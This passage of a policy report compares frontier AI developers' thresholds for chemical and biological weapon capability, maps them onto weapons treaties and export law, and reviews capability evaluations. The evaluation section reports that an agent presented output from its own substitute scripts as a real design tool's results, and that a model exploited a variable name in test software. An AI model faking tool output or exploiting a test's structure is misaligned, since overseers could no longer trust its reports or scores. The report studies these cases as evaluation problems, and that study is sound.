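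The rewrite does not appear to have changed the biological and chemical tiers. The August announcement contains no new thresholds for them and is mostly about monitoring, alignment and the security of research computers. When OpenAI assessed Astra in September, it still used the two Critical conditions for cybersecurity from the April 2025 document. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release. Until OpenAI publishes something new, the April 2025 wording is the best guide to High and Critical.

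Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical grade is a condition on continuing development rather than a ban: the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level for cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Biology might take longer, since a company cannot patch the world's defences against a new pathogen the way it can patch software, but the framework sets no minimum delay.

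### Scales that grade harm or remaining risk

Google DeepMind has dropped its early distinction between amateurs and experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, separates its two CBRN levels by how much harm could follow. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in Google's reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The lower Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, covers uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

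Neither of Google's levels depends on novelty or autonomy, which avoids the gaps that appear when a company defines tiers by particular combinations of person and weapon. An expert's moderately dangerous new agent, which can fall between OpenAI's two tiers, would probably belong in Google's Tracked level if the expert's resources were modest. But a grader must estimate harm, which is harder than checking whether a model can help a novice with a defined task.

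The phrase "expected harm" makes the estimate even harder. In mathematics, it usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by 0.1 percentage points would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. One that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 50 people by 10 percentage points would add five. By that measure the first model is 200 times worse, although it would probably never contribute to an attack. But "at severe scale" could also mean that each attack must be severe, in which case the second model would not count at all.

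Google's levels also do not trigger fixed responses. A model at the Tracked level needs an assessment of residual risk before release, and one at the Critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In both, Google may consider other companies' releases, and may judge that its own model adds little risk if a comparable one is already public with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer follows it, standards could settle at the level of the least careful developer.

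Meta's 2025 framework more directly grades the risk that remains after safeguards. Alongside the outcomes CB1 and CB2, it has three risk levels. A model is Moderate if it gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta may release it. A High model gives significant uplift but would not enable anyone to carry out the scenario, and Meta should hold it back until safeguards bring it down to Moderate. A Critical model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta should stop developing it if the risk cannot be reduced in the planned form of release. Meta should therefore not release a model while it is rated High, whereas OpenAI can release a High model with its capability unchanged if the safeguards are good enough.

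xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, chose a limit on behaviour. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, including those on biological and chemical weapons. This is easy to measure, but it grades the refusals and not the model behind them. A weak model that answered everything would fail, while an extremely capable one that answered 4% of the questions would pass. The limit is also less strict than it sounds. If each question had an independent 5% chance of an answer, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one. Real refusals are not independent, but a rate per question is still a poor measure of what a persistent person could learn.

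The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable outcomes, which together create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone calls for a halt to development, deployment or both. A model's zone depends on where the developer will deploy it, where the threat comes from and which abilities make the threat possible. The same model could therefore be green in a closed laboratory and yellow on a public website, whereas a scale based only on capability would grade it the same in both.

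### The scales side by side

The table uses each developer's own distinctions. A dash means that the definition does not depend on that factor.

| Scale and tier | Actor helped | Novelty | Severity | Autonomy | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novice | Known threats | No figure in the tier itself | — | Strong security; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Expert, or nobody if fully automated | Novel, or regulated if automated | "Highly dangerous" for the expert route | Full cycle without human intervention is one route | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified |
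| Anthropic: non-novel (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Non-novel | "Catastrophic" | — | Keep or improve current protections |
| Anthropic: novel (CB-2) | Well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | — | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
| Google: Tracked | Low to medium resourced | — | "Significant but not severe" | — | Residual risk assessment before release |
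| Google: Critical | Low to medium resourced | — | "Severe" | — | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
| Meta: CB1 | Low or moderate skill | Known | Medium impact | — | Set by a separate grade: Moderate, High or Critical |
| Meta: CB2 | High skill | Equivalent to known agents | High impact | — | As for CB1 |
| xAI | Any user | — | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | — | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
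| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | Red line marks intolerable outcomes | Depends on the scenario | Monitor, restrict or suspend, by zone |

Only OpenAI's Critical tier treats automation as a separate route to these weapons. Under the others, a model connected to laboratory equipment would reach a higher tier only if the connection let it help more people or cause more harm. That is defensible, but it makes sense to watch for full automation separately because it would remove the need for hands-on skill.

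The developers' responses to the novel tier differ more than their definitions of it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has a suitable standard. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic must apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, in which any developer at this threshold makes a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by misusing or stealing the model. It does not promise to meet that standard alone.

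### How much harm counts

Most of these tiers depend on a word such as "severe" or "catastrophic", and the developers who have defined that word with a number have chosen very different numbers.

| Source | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, legal-compliance framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
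| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons only | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

OpenAI's two figures come from two documents. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company describes the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI (2026)), with the new document applying the relevant parts to the law. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 200 in money and, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, by a factor of at least 40 in lives.

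The compliance document has three CBRN tiers. Tier 2 is worded the same as High, and Tier 3 the same as Critical. Tier 1 is for models that offer minimal advantage over public information or give experts minor help, which is roughly what Low and Medium covered in 2023. OpenAI has brought back a bottom tier for regulators after removing it from its own system.

A 40-fold difference in the harm figure leaves the tiers unchanged because OpenAI uses the figure to decide which dangers belong in the document, and the tiers to describe a model's capabilities relating to one of them. The High tier's definition contains no number, so it is unclear from the definition whether helping with a small attack is enough for a model to reach that tier.

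Suppose a model could help a chemistry graduate kill 200 people in an attack with a known agent. The harm would exceed xAI's figure and the one in OpenAI's compliance document, but fall well short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework. The model would still seem to fit the wording of High. Google would probably place it at the Tracked level. Anthropic's classification would depend on the word "catastrophic", which its policy generally reserves for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Read strictly, that would exclude nearly all chemical attacks, even though the threshold is named partly after chemical weapons. Anthropic presumably intends a looser reading, but its policy gives no figure that would settle the question.

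The 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Both death tolls are far below any of the death figures in the developers' tiers, although by one FBI estimate the letters caused more than $1 billion in damage, which would meet the financial test in OpenAI's compliance document. The tiers are mainly meant for attacks worse than those terrorists have so far carried out with chemical or biological weapons.

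OpenAI says it chose a high figure to keep attention on the worst cases, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. The argument for a lower figure is that victims of an attack that kills 60 people would consider it severe. A low figure also gives the developer more evidence, because small attacks are more common than large ones. Using both, as OpenAI now does, seems sensible as long as the company always makes clear which one it means.

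### Proposals from outside the companies

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, follow up on the promise that companies had made in Seoul. They propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. They want developers and governments to set limits before harm occurs, and to accept "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are scarce and the models change quickly.

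An intolerable-risk threshold is a single limit that a model may not cross unless its developer reduces the risk. A system of tiers also includes lower thresholds, which give the developer time to prepare. A single threshold is easier for a government to enforce, but it relies heavily on one judgement, with no earlier warning if that judgement is wrong. The Berkeley proposal to act on imperfect thresholds is persuasive for pandemic-scale harm, because a disaster could happen before good data are available. It is less persuasive for tiers that restrict everyday chemistry, where a mistake would affect many legitimate users at once.

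Chan and colleagues' rule of thumb rates a biological AI tool partly by what else its user has access to. The company tiers have no close equivalent, because a company grades its own model and may not know what else a customer has. The rule suits specialised design models, which lack the general abilities that the company thresholds describe, but their review gives no test for telling a moderate risk from a high one.

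BioTIER, from Marshall and colleagues, classifies requests rather than models, so developers could use it alongside any of the company scales. A developer might use a capability threshold to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and BioTIER's categories to decide which questions those safeguards should block.

### Quantity and ordinary chemistry

None of these scales grades models by how much of a substance they could help someone make. The chemical treaty's thresholds run from 100 grams to hundreds of tonnes, but the phrase "create known biological or chemical threats" in OpenAI's High tier could refer to a sample or a stockpile. The harm figures partly make up for this, since killing thousands of people with an ordinary toxic chemical requires a lot of it. A grader still has to estimate the quantity from the number of deaths, and that estimate depends heavily on the circumstances of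 the attack.

Leaving quantity out of the tiers makes sense for contagious pathogens but is harder to justify for chemicals. A model might help much more with making a small sample than with large-scale production, or the reverse. The companies that merge chemistry and biology into one category have no obvious place to record this difference.

The scales do not run from beneficial synthesis to mass production either, and a model at any tier can help make a medicine. OpenAI's Tier 1 and the green zone of the Shanghai framework come closest to a tier for beneficial work, but both mean that a model poses little danger, not that a piece of work is useful.

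Mass production, at the other end of the illustrative ladder, has no tier of its own. A model that helped a government produce tonnes of a familiar nerve agent would not meet the definition of Critical at OpenAI, CB-2 at Anthropic or CB2 at Meta, because the agent is neither novel nor biological. Google's two levels cover only actors with low to medium resources. The closest threshold was for state weapons programmes, which Anthropic added in March 2025 but no longer includes in its policy.

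## Matching AI tiers to existing controls

Existing law grades substances, quantities, facilities, experiments and transfers. AI companies mostly grade a model by whom it could help, how novel the threat would be and how much harm could follow. Nobody designed the two systems to fit together, so a developer that wants to rely on outside controls has to work out which of those controls would stop someone its model had helped.

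The formula for added risk shows why this matters. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a licensing rule stops three in four of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chances fall to 0.25% and 0.75%, so the uplift drops from 2 percentage points to 0.5 with no change to the model. Where no such rule exists, the developer's own safeguards have to do all the work. (The calculation assumes that the rule works equally well against people with and without the model.)

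### The ladder in both systems

No official scheme matches AI tiers to legal controls. In the table below, "stated" means the wording of a framework, treaty or regulation covers the rung, and "inferred" means the match is a judgement. All the gaps in the last column are inferred.

| Rung | Nearest AI tier | Legal controls that apply | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial synthesis | OpenAI's Tier 1, or the green zone of the Shanghai framework (inferred) | Drug and workplace safety law; treaty declarations by some large plants (stated) | The cost of refusing useful work |
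| Ambiguous dual-use work | None for models; BioTIER's middle set for biology questions (inferred) | US gain-of-function policy, at institutions with federal funding; export rules on known weapons uses (stated) | Early chemical research, and US biology at institutions without federal money |
| Small amounts of a toxic substance | None, because company tiers do not depend on quantity (inferred) | Schedule 1 rules; select agent registration above the exempt amounts; poisons laws (stated) | Advice about an unlisted substance |
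| A known mass-casualty agent | OpenAI's High; Anthropic's CB-1 (stated) | Both weapons treaties; schedules; select agent rules; export licences (stated) | Help for experts that draws on published facts |
| A novel agent | OpenAI's Critical; Anthropic's CB-2 (stated) | The general purpose criterion; export rules on known weapons uses (stated) | A moderately dangerous new agent whose maker hides its purpose |
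| Mass production | None for chemicals; OpenAI's Critical if a system makes a biological agent unaided (inferred) | Chemical declarations and inspections; the biological treaty's ban, without inspectors (stated) | A downloaded model's help to a state making a familiar nerve agent |

Some law applies at every tier, but it is weaker for novel chemical and biological agents. Officials can control known agents through lists, registrations and licences, but for novel ones they have little more than a ban that depends on showing what the agent is for. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, place a model in a higher tier if it can help create novel agents. A developer's safeguards therefore matter most for novel agents, where the fewest outside controls would catch a mistake.

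An agent can also be public knowledge before any schedule lists it, as the Novichok agents were for decades. Under today's definitions, a model that helped an expert make one in those years would probably not count as enabling a novel threat, so it could miss OpenAI's Critical tier, and the Schedule 1 rules would not cover the agent either.

Chan and colleagues come closest to a published match, though only for biology. They rate the risk of each AI capability and list where someone can control it. For instance, they rate AI drug screening as moderate risk and would control what people use the results for. They rate experiments run by AI agents as high risk and would require human authorisation, a restricted computing environment and logs.

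Their review also assigns an owner to each control and identifies the gaps. For regulators, the gap is the lack of any binding system to verify DNA synthesis or access to AI models. The US screening policy of November 2026 fills part of that gap for suppliers to federally funded buyers, but it does not cover access to models.

### Four cases

A team at a drug company uses a general model to read the literature and a specialised design model to propose molecules for heart disease. Few weapons controls apply, because the team has a medical purpose and no listed material. If the general model is in OpenAI's High tier, its safeguards still apply to the team, and the most likely failure is that the model refuses harmless work. The design model probably has no tier, since the AI companies' thresholds describe general models.

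Suppose the team screens out several hundred candidates as too toxic and keeps the rejects in a file, including a few that appear extremely poisonous. Quantity thresholds don't apply because there is no physical material, the molecules aren't on any control list, and the export rule on weapons uses applies only if the company knows of such a use. The best protection is the company's own rule about who may open and share the file. Chan and colleagues cite a proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would tighten controls on biological datasets according to how much they could contribute to the misuse of AI. A similar system could apply to toxicity data.

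The law provides more of the control at a factory. Suppose a plant turns 5 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2B precursor into an ordinary industrial product, and its operator asks a general model to help plan an expansion to 15 tonnes. The site already has to declare its use, and the expansion would take it past the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. No AI tier would change. The developer has a record of the production-planning question and the government has the declaration, but neither sees the other's record.

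A filter that reacted to the chemical's name would stop the factory getting help with leaks and worker safety. Inspectors can compare stocks with output and a developer cannot, so the developer can reasonably leave quantity to them and look for requests that do not fit the product. This works less well for a small site, because a plant that used 900 kilograms a year would declare nothing under the Schedule 2B rules and would not be due an inspection.

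A licensed US laboratory that studies a regulated toxin has the opposite problem. To test an antitoxin, it holds more than the exempt amount, so it has had to meet the select agent rules. If the toxin is ricin or saxitoxin, the laboratory must also follow the Schedule 1 rules. Yet a High-tier model would by default treat the laboratory's staff like any other users, because the tier applies to the model rather than the user.

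Registration is stronger evidence than a job title, since a government has checked these people in connection with this toxin. Developers could sensibly count it towards trusted access. But it only authorises people to possess the toxin, not to receive advice about it, and it does not show that a question belongs to the registered project. The US government also keeps the list of registered laboratories confidential, so a developer would have to rely on documents the laboratory supplied.

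The hardest case is an AI agent that places orders. For example, a small biotechnology company might give an agent a budget and a goal, and the agent then buys DNA and books experiments at an automated laboratory abroad. Each supplier can check the company that pays, but governments designed these checks for human customers who could explain an order. If the company has no federal funding, the US screening policy does not require it to use an approved supplier.

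Whether the agent is in OpenAI's Critical tier depends on what it could do. An agent that makes detergent enzymes with no human involvement is not in that tier unless it could also complete the full cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat. The supplier sees only what the agent orders, not what else it could do. Chan and colleagues would test the agent and its tools as one system, because tools can make it more capable than the bare model. They would also give it only the permissions it needs and have a person authorise safety-critical actions.

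Export law is also difficult to apply because some of its duties depend on what the exporter knows. US regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. It is unclear whether a company "knows" about a warning sign that its AI agent processed but no employee read. Requiring a named employee to approve each order would remove most of that doubt but slow orders somewhat.

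### What counts as "regulated"

OpenAI's Critical tier is linked unusually directly to the law because it includes a system that can make a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. OpenAI does not say whose regulations count. HIV would not qualify under the US select agent list, but it would under Canada's licensing rules, which cover nearly every microbe that makes people seriously ill. Whether an automated system is Critical could therefore depend on which country's rules apply.

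OpenAI probably intends a narrow reading, since it associates this tier with an agent that could kill millions of people. But because the tier refers to law, a model's grade depends on regulators' decisions about pathogens. US officials review the select agent list every two years, and if they removed an entry, a model's grade could fall even though the model had not changed. Naming a list and its date would help, as would describing the hazard.

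The High tier is vague in a different way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. An inspector can weigh a chemical to see whether a laboratory has passed 100 grams, but nobody can check a High grade that way. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent just because both trigger duties would therefore be a mistake.

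### Control by function instead of name

The gaps around novel agents have led to proposals to control materials by what they do. A functional rule for DNA orders would ask whether a sequence is likely to produce a harmful effect, as well as whether it resembles one on a list. Chan and colleagues favour this approach, citing interviews with 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy. The interviewees stressed the need for functional screening, and 74% wanted clearer governance standards.

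Parts of the law already work without naming every agent or chemical they cover. The new US gain-of-function policy starts from seven outcomes, and the chemical schedules list some families by shared structure. The catch-all rule for exports covers unlisted items if the exporter knows of a weapons purpose. The US version is *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and officials must refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon.

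An export rule based on the buyer's purpose cannot catch an exporter who doesn't know what the buyer intends. A functional rule could, because a dangerous property is present whatever the buyer says, but it would also flag harmless orders. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, ten of which are dangerous, and a functional test catches all ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. Many of these harmless orders would come from medical researchers.

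Lawyers would also worry that functional rules are too uncertain. A chemist can look up a name in a schedule before starting work, but a functional rule may depend on a prediction that competent experts would disagree about. It is hard to justify prison for someone who could not have known that a molecule was illegal. For exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security can partly address this by notifying a company individually that a particular sale needs a licence, but only after an official has spotted the risk.

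Making a functional rule more precise creates a security problem, because a wrongdoer could learn from it exactly which properties make a substance dangerous. Secrecy can help. Chan and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a system that checks orders against a controlled hazard database without revealing the customer's sequence or the database's contents. But people cannot plan to comply with a rule they are not allowed to read, so secrecy worsens the problem of legal certainty.

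A reasonable compromise is to base criminal offences and possession licences on lists of named agents, and to use function to decide which orders, experiments or model outputs deserve a closer look. A mistaken flag would then take up some of a researcher's time and require an explanation. The general purpose criterion would still cover any agent that the lists and tests missed.

### Technical information and public research

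Most of the controls on the ladder apply to materials. Export law also covers information, which makes it the closest legal match for what an AI model supplies. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two American systems. The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods and related technology, including proprietary information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and related technical data.

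Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. If an American scientist in Boston shows a French colleague controlled production data, the law treats this as an export to France. The dual-use rules allow some transfers of biological technology to citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence, so this transfer might be legal. The military rules have no such allowance for biological agents, even for close allies.

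The dual-use rules largely exempt public information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, unclassified technology and software are exempt once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. This includes library books, talks at open conferences, posts on public websites, and manuscripts sent to a journal that the author intends to become public on acceptance.

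A companion rule, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), exempts the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish, but not controlled information they receive for the research. A university team may therefore be able to share its findings with a foreign student, but not the confidential company data it started from.

These exemptions protect open science, but they also mean that publishing something dangerous can remove it from export control. Under an exception for guns, a file that is ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm's frame or receiver remains controlled even if it is on the internet. Lawmakers could similarly control a few files that a machine could turn directly into a dangerous biological material. They would need to define those files narrowly, because medicine routinely uses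 genetic sequences.

### Model output

According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, AI output can clearly fall under existing export law because the definitions depend on what information is for, not on who or what produced it, although the agencies have given no authoritative guidance.

The argument is strongest for unpublished information, but many answers mix published facts with new conclusions. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can combine it into information no single source contains, which may be newly controlled. A reply to one user is not available to the public, so the exemption for published material may not cover the new part. If a public model sends controlled information to a foreign citizen, the developer or the company running the model could be responsible for the export.

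This gives companies a legal reason to find out what information their models can provide, which Bloomfield and colleagues count as a benefit. But export law matches AI tiers poorly. It depends on the information and the recipient's nationality, while OpenAI's High tier depends on whether a model helps a novice enough. One specialised answer to a foreign expert could violate export law even if the model is below High. A model could also give an American novice serious help from published sources without any export taking place.

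### Weights and access

Anyone with suitable computers can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers it learns during training. In January 2025 the US government created an export classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The classification graded models by computing power, which Raman and colleagues describe as a common first filter for deciding which models need more oversight. But computing power is a poor guide to biological danger, because a specialised design model that produces hazardous designs can need far less of it than a general model. Such a model could have fallen outside the rule.

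The government never enforced that rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms. The classification for weights ended on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule on chemical and biological weapons uses could still apply to unpublished weights if a developer knew the recipient wanted them for such a weapon.

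By then the government had tried to control access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The department was concerned about cyberattacks, but the legal theory would apply equally to chemistry and biology. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

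Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives several reasons to doubt the order's legal basis. Controlled technology has to be necessary for some other controlled item, and the letter did not name one. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that the agency lacked that power.

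An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal did not settle whether access to a model can be an export. A control based on nationality is also poorly targeted for this purpose, because it blocks a British vaccine researcher but not an American planning a poisoning.

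Export law does even less to restrict models that anyone can download. Their weights probably count as published, at least where the licence does not restrict sharing, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once weights are public. Requiring a licence before publication would raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The decision to publish a potentially dangerous open design tool may therefore be the last chance to restrict access to it.

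Export law can make it harder to grade a model. Specialists who test one for dangerous biological knowledge may produce controlled information, and many of the best specialists are not American, so sharing it with them may require a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. A separate rule forbids Americans from providing any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. The three lawyers think honest safety testing should not count as such a service, but they want the government to say so explicitly.

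In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to carry out such tests without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records that officials can inspect and undergo periodic audits. Their proposal is better because the test results could be among the most sensitive information a company holds.

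## Testing which tier a model belongs in

A model belongs in OpenAI's High tier or Anthropic's CB-1 tier if it could help a novice make a known weapon. Nobody can test that directly without helping someone make a weapon, so testers use safer substitutes. The quickest are question sets, which a computer can run and mark within hours. The most realistic are laboratory trials, which can involve more than a hundred people for a summer. Developers now release models only weeks apart, and most of the published evidence comes from the quicker tests.

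### Question sets

Question sets measure what a model knows. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions describe problems that arise in virology laboratories, some with photographs. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others, so guessing earns a low score.

SecureBio had nearly three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biological filters off scored about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, and did equally well on a revised VCT that is harder to beat with shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 58% on both. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved slightly on questions about human pathogens, but it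 did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change in biological capabilities".

A VCT score nearly three times the expert baseline does not mean that a user can make a weapon. Virologists who get about a fifth of these questions right still grow and study viruses for a living, because they can repeat experiments, ask colleagues and rely on manual skill, none of which the VCT measures. Each question also describes the problem clearly in an expert's words, whereas a beginner would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and then describe it. Even with a correct answer, the user would still need materials, equipment and a place to work.

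A rough calculation shows how much depends on the user. Suppose a project poses ten separate problems, and one wrong answer is enough to ruin it. A model that is right 61% of the time would get through all ten about 0.7% of the time. With a user who could spot and correct half of its mistakes, the figure would be about 11%. (Real problems are not independent and people can try again, so neither number is a forecast.)

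SecureBio's 61% also leaves out any questions the model refused. Scores are hard to compare when tests treat refusals differently, and the scoring rule can put the same answers above or below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a 60-question test of practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The threshold was 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63.3% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right, which implies 38 correct answers, 16 full or partial refusals and 6 mistakes. Dropping the refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

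Developers can avoid the problem of refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained not to refuse. Outside testers do not always get access to one. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets. When a model refuses 90% of the questions, a score corrected for refusals covers only a tenth of the test, and the model is most likely to refuse the questions that matter most.

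OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", and turning scores into a grade still takes judgement. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on 156 questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, above the threshold of 36.4%. It scored 41.4% on a set based on published procedures, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI also thinks two of its sets may be close to saturation, where scores no longer separate better models from worse ones.

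Meta has rated a model's risk using question sets alone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small model for writing software, which scored no better on chemistry and biology than three models that anyone could already download. Meta rated it Moderate and released it. The comparison supports Meta's claim that the release adds little to the existing risk, but it does not show that the model is harmless.

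Meta also did not test the effects of retraining the model for harmful use, because it assumed that a wrongdoer would not be an expert in AI. This assumption is optimistic for a model with public weights, since one expert can retrain it and share the result with non-experts.

### Simulated tasks

A simulated task tests whether a model can complete a long piece of work on a computer. In one SecureBio task, an agent reads scientific papers about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Rebuilding these tools is ordinary, useful work, so the result is evidence of general research skill rather than of an ability to cause harm.

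OpenAI tests for Critical capability by asking models to predict the results of unpublished biological experiments, so the model cannot have read the answers. One test concerns how mutations change the activity of a human protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction, against a threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on the other three tests.

OpenAI set most of these thresholds with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and regards them as preliminary. The tests are less dangerous, and mostly easier, than the design work they stand in for. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is below Critical, but a high score would not prove that it could design a pathogen.

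A low score can also come from a bad test. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one right answer. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%, which is strange because Astra is the stronger model.

Another simulation is relevant to OpenAI's second route to Critical, in which a system makes a biological threat with no human intervention. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which Sequitur Research designed. GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated project, involving harmless organisms, that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the work, operated virtual instruments and dealt with experimental mistakes, with no human guidance once it had started.

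The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. A simulation also includes only the faults its designers thought of, while real laboratories have others, such as the racks that jam at night in the A-Lab.

Simulated tasks need careful grading as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the agent could not run protein design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's. A person noticed, but an automatic grader that only checked for a plausible output file might have recorded a success.

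### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists ask a model their own questions and judge how dangerous the answers are. They can follow up on a promising reply and find problems that no question set covers.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave seven experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. The experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected graduate students and researchers from other fields to benefit most, provided they already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person.

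These are predictions about users the experts never watched. A specialist may fill a gap in an answer without noticing that a beginner would be stuck there. A specialist may also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much a fact they have known for 20 years would help a student.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded, as Turner quotes them, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI has good reason to keep the details secret, but this means outsiders can't check the conclusion. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, but OpenAI's Critical tier is partly about help for experts, who would question the model much more rigorously.

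Testers can also try out a model's advice in a laboratory. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* discusses how SecureBio has checked AI-written protocols this way. Such a check can show whether the instructions work, but not whether a novice would succeed with them, because a trained scientist may correct small errors out of habit.

### Uplift trials on paper and on computers

An uplift trial tries to measure *p₁* − *p₀*, the bracketed term in the formula for added risk, using a safe substitute for the real task. Organisers divide similar people into groups, ideally at random, and give one group an AI model as well as the internet.

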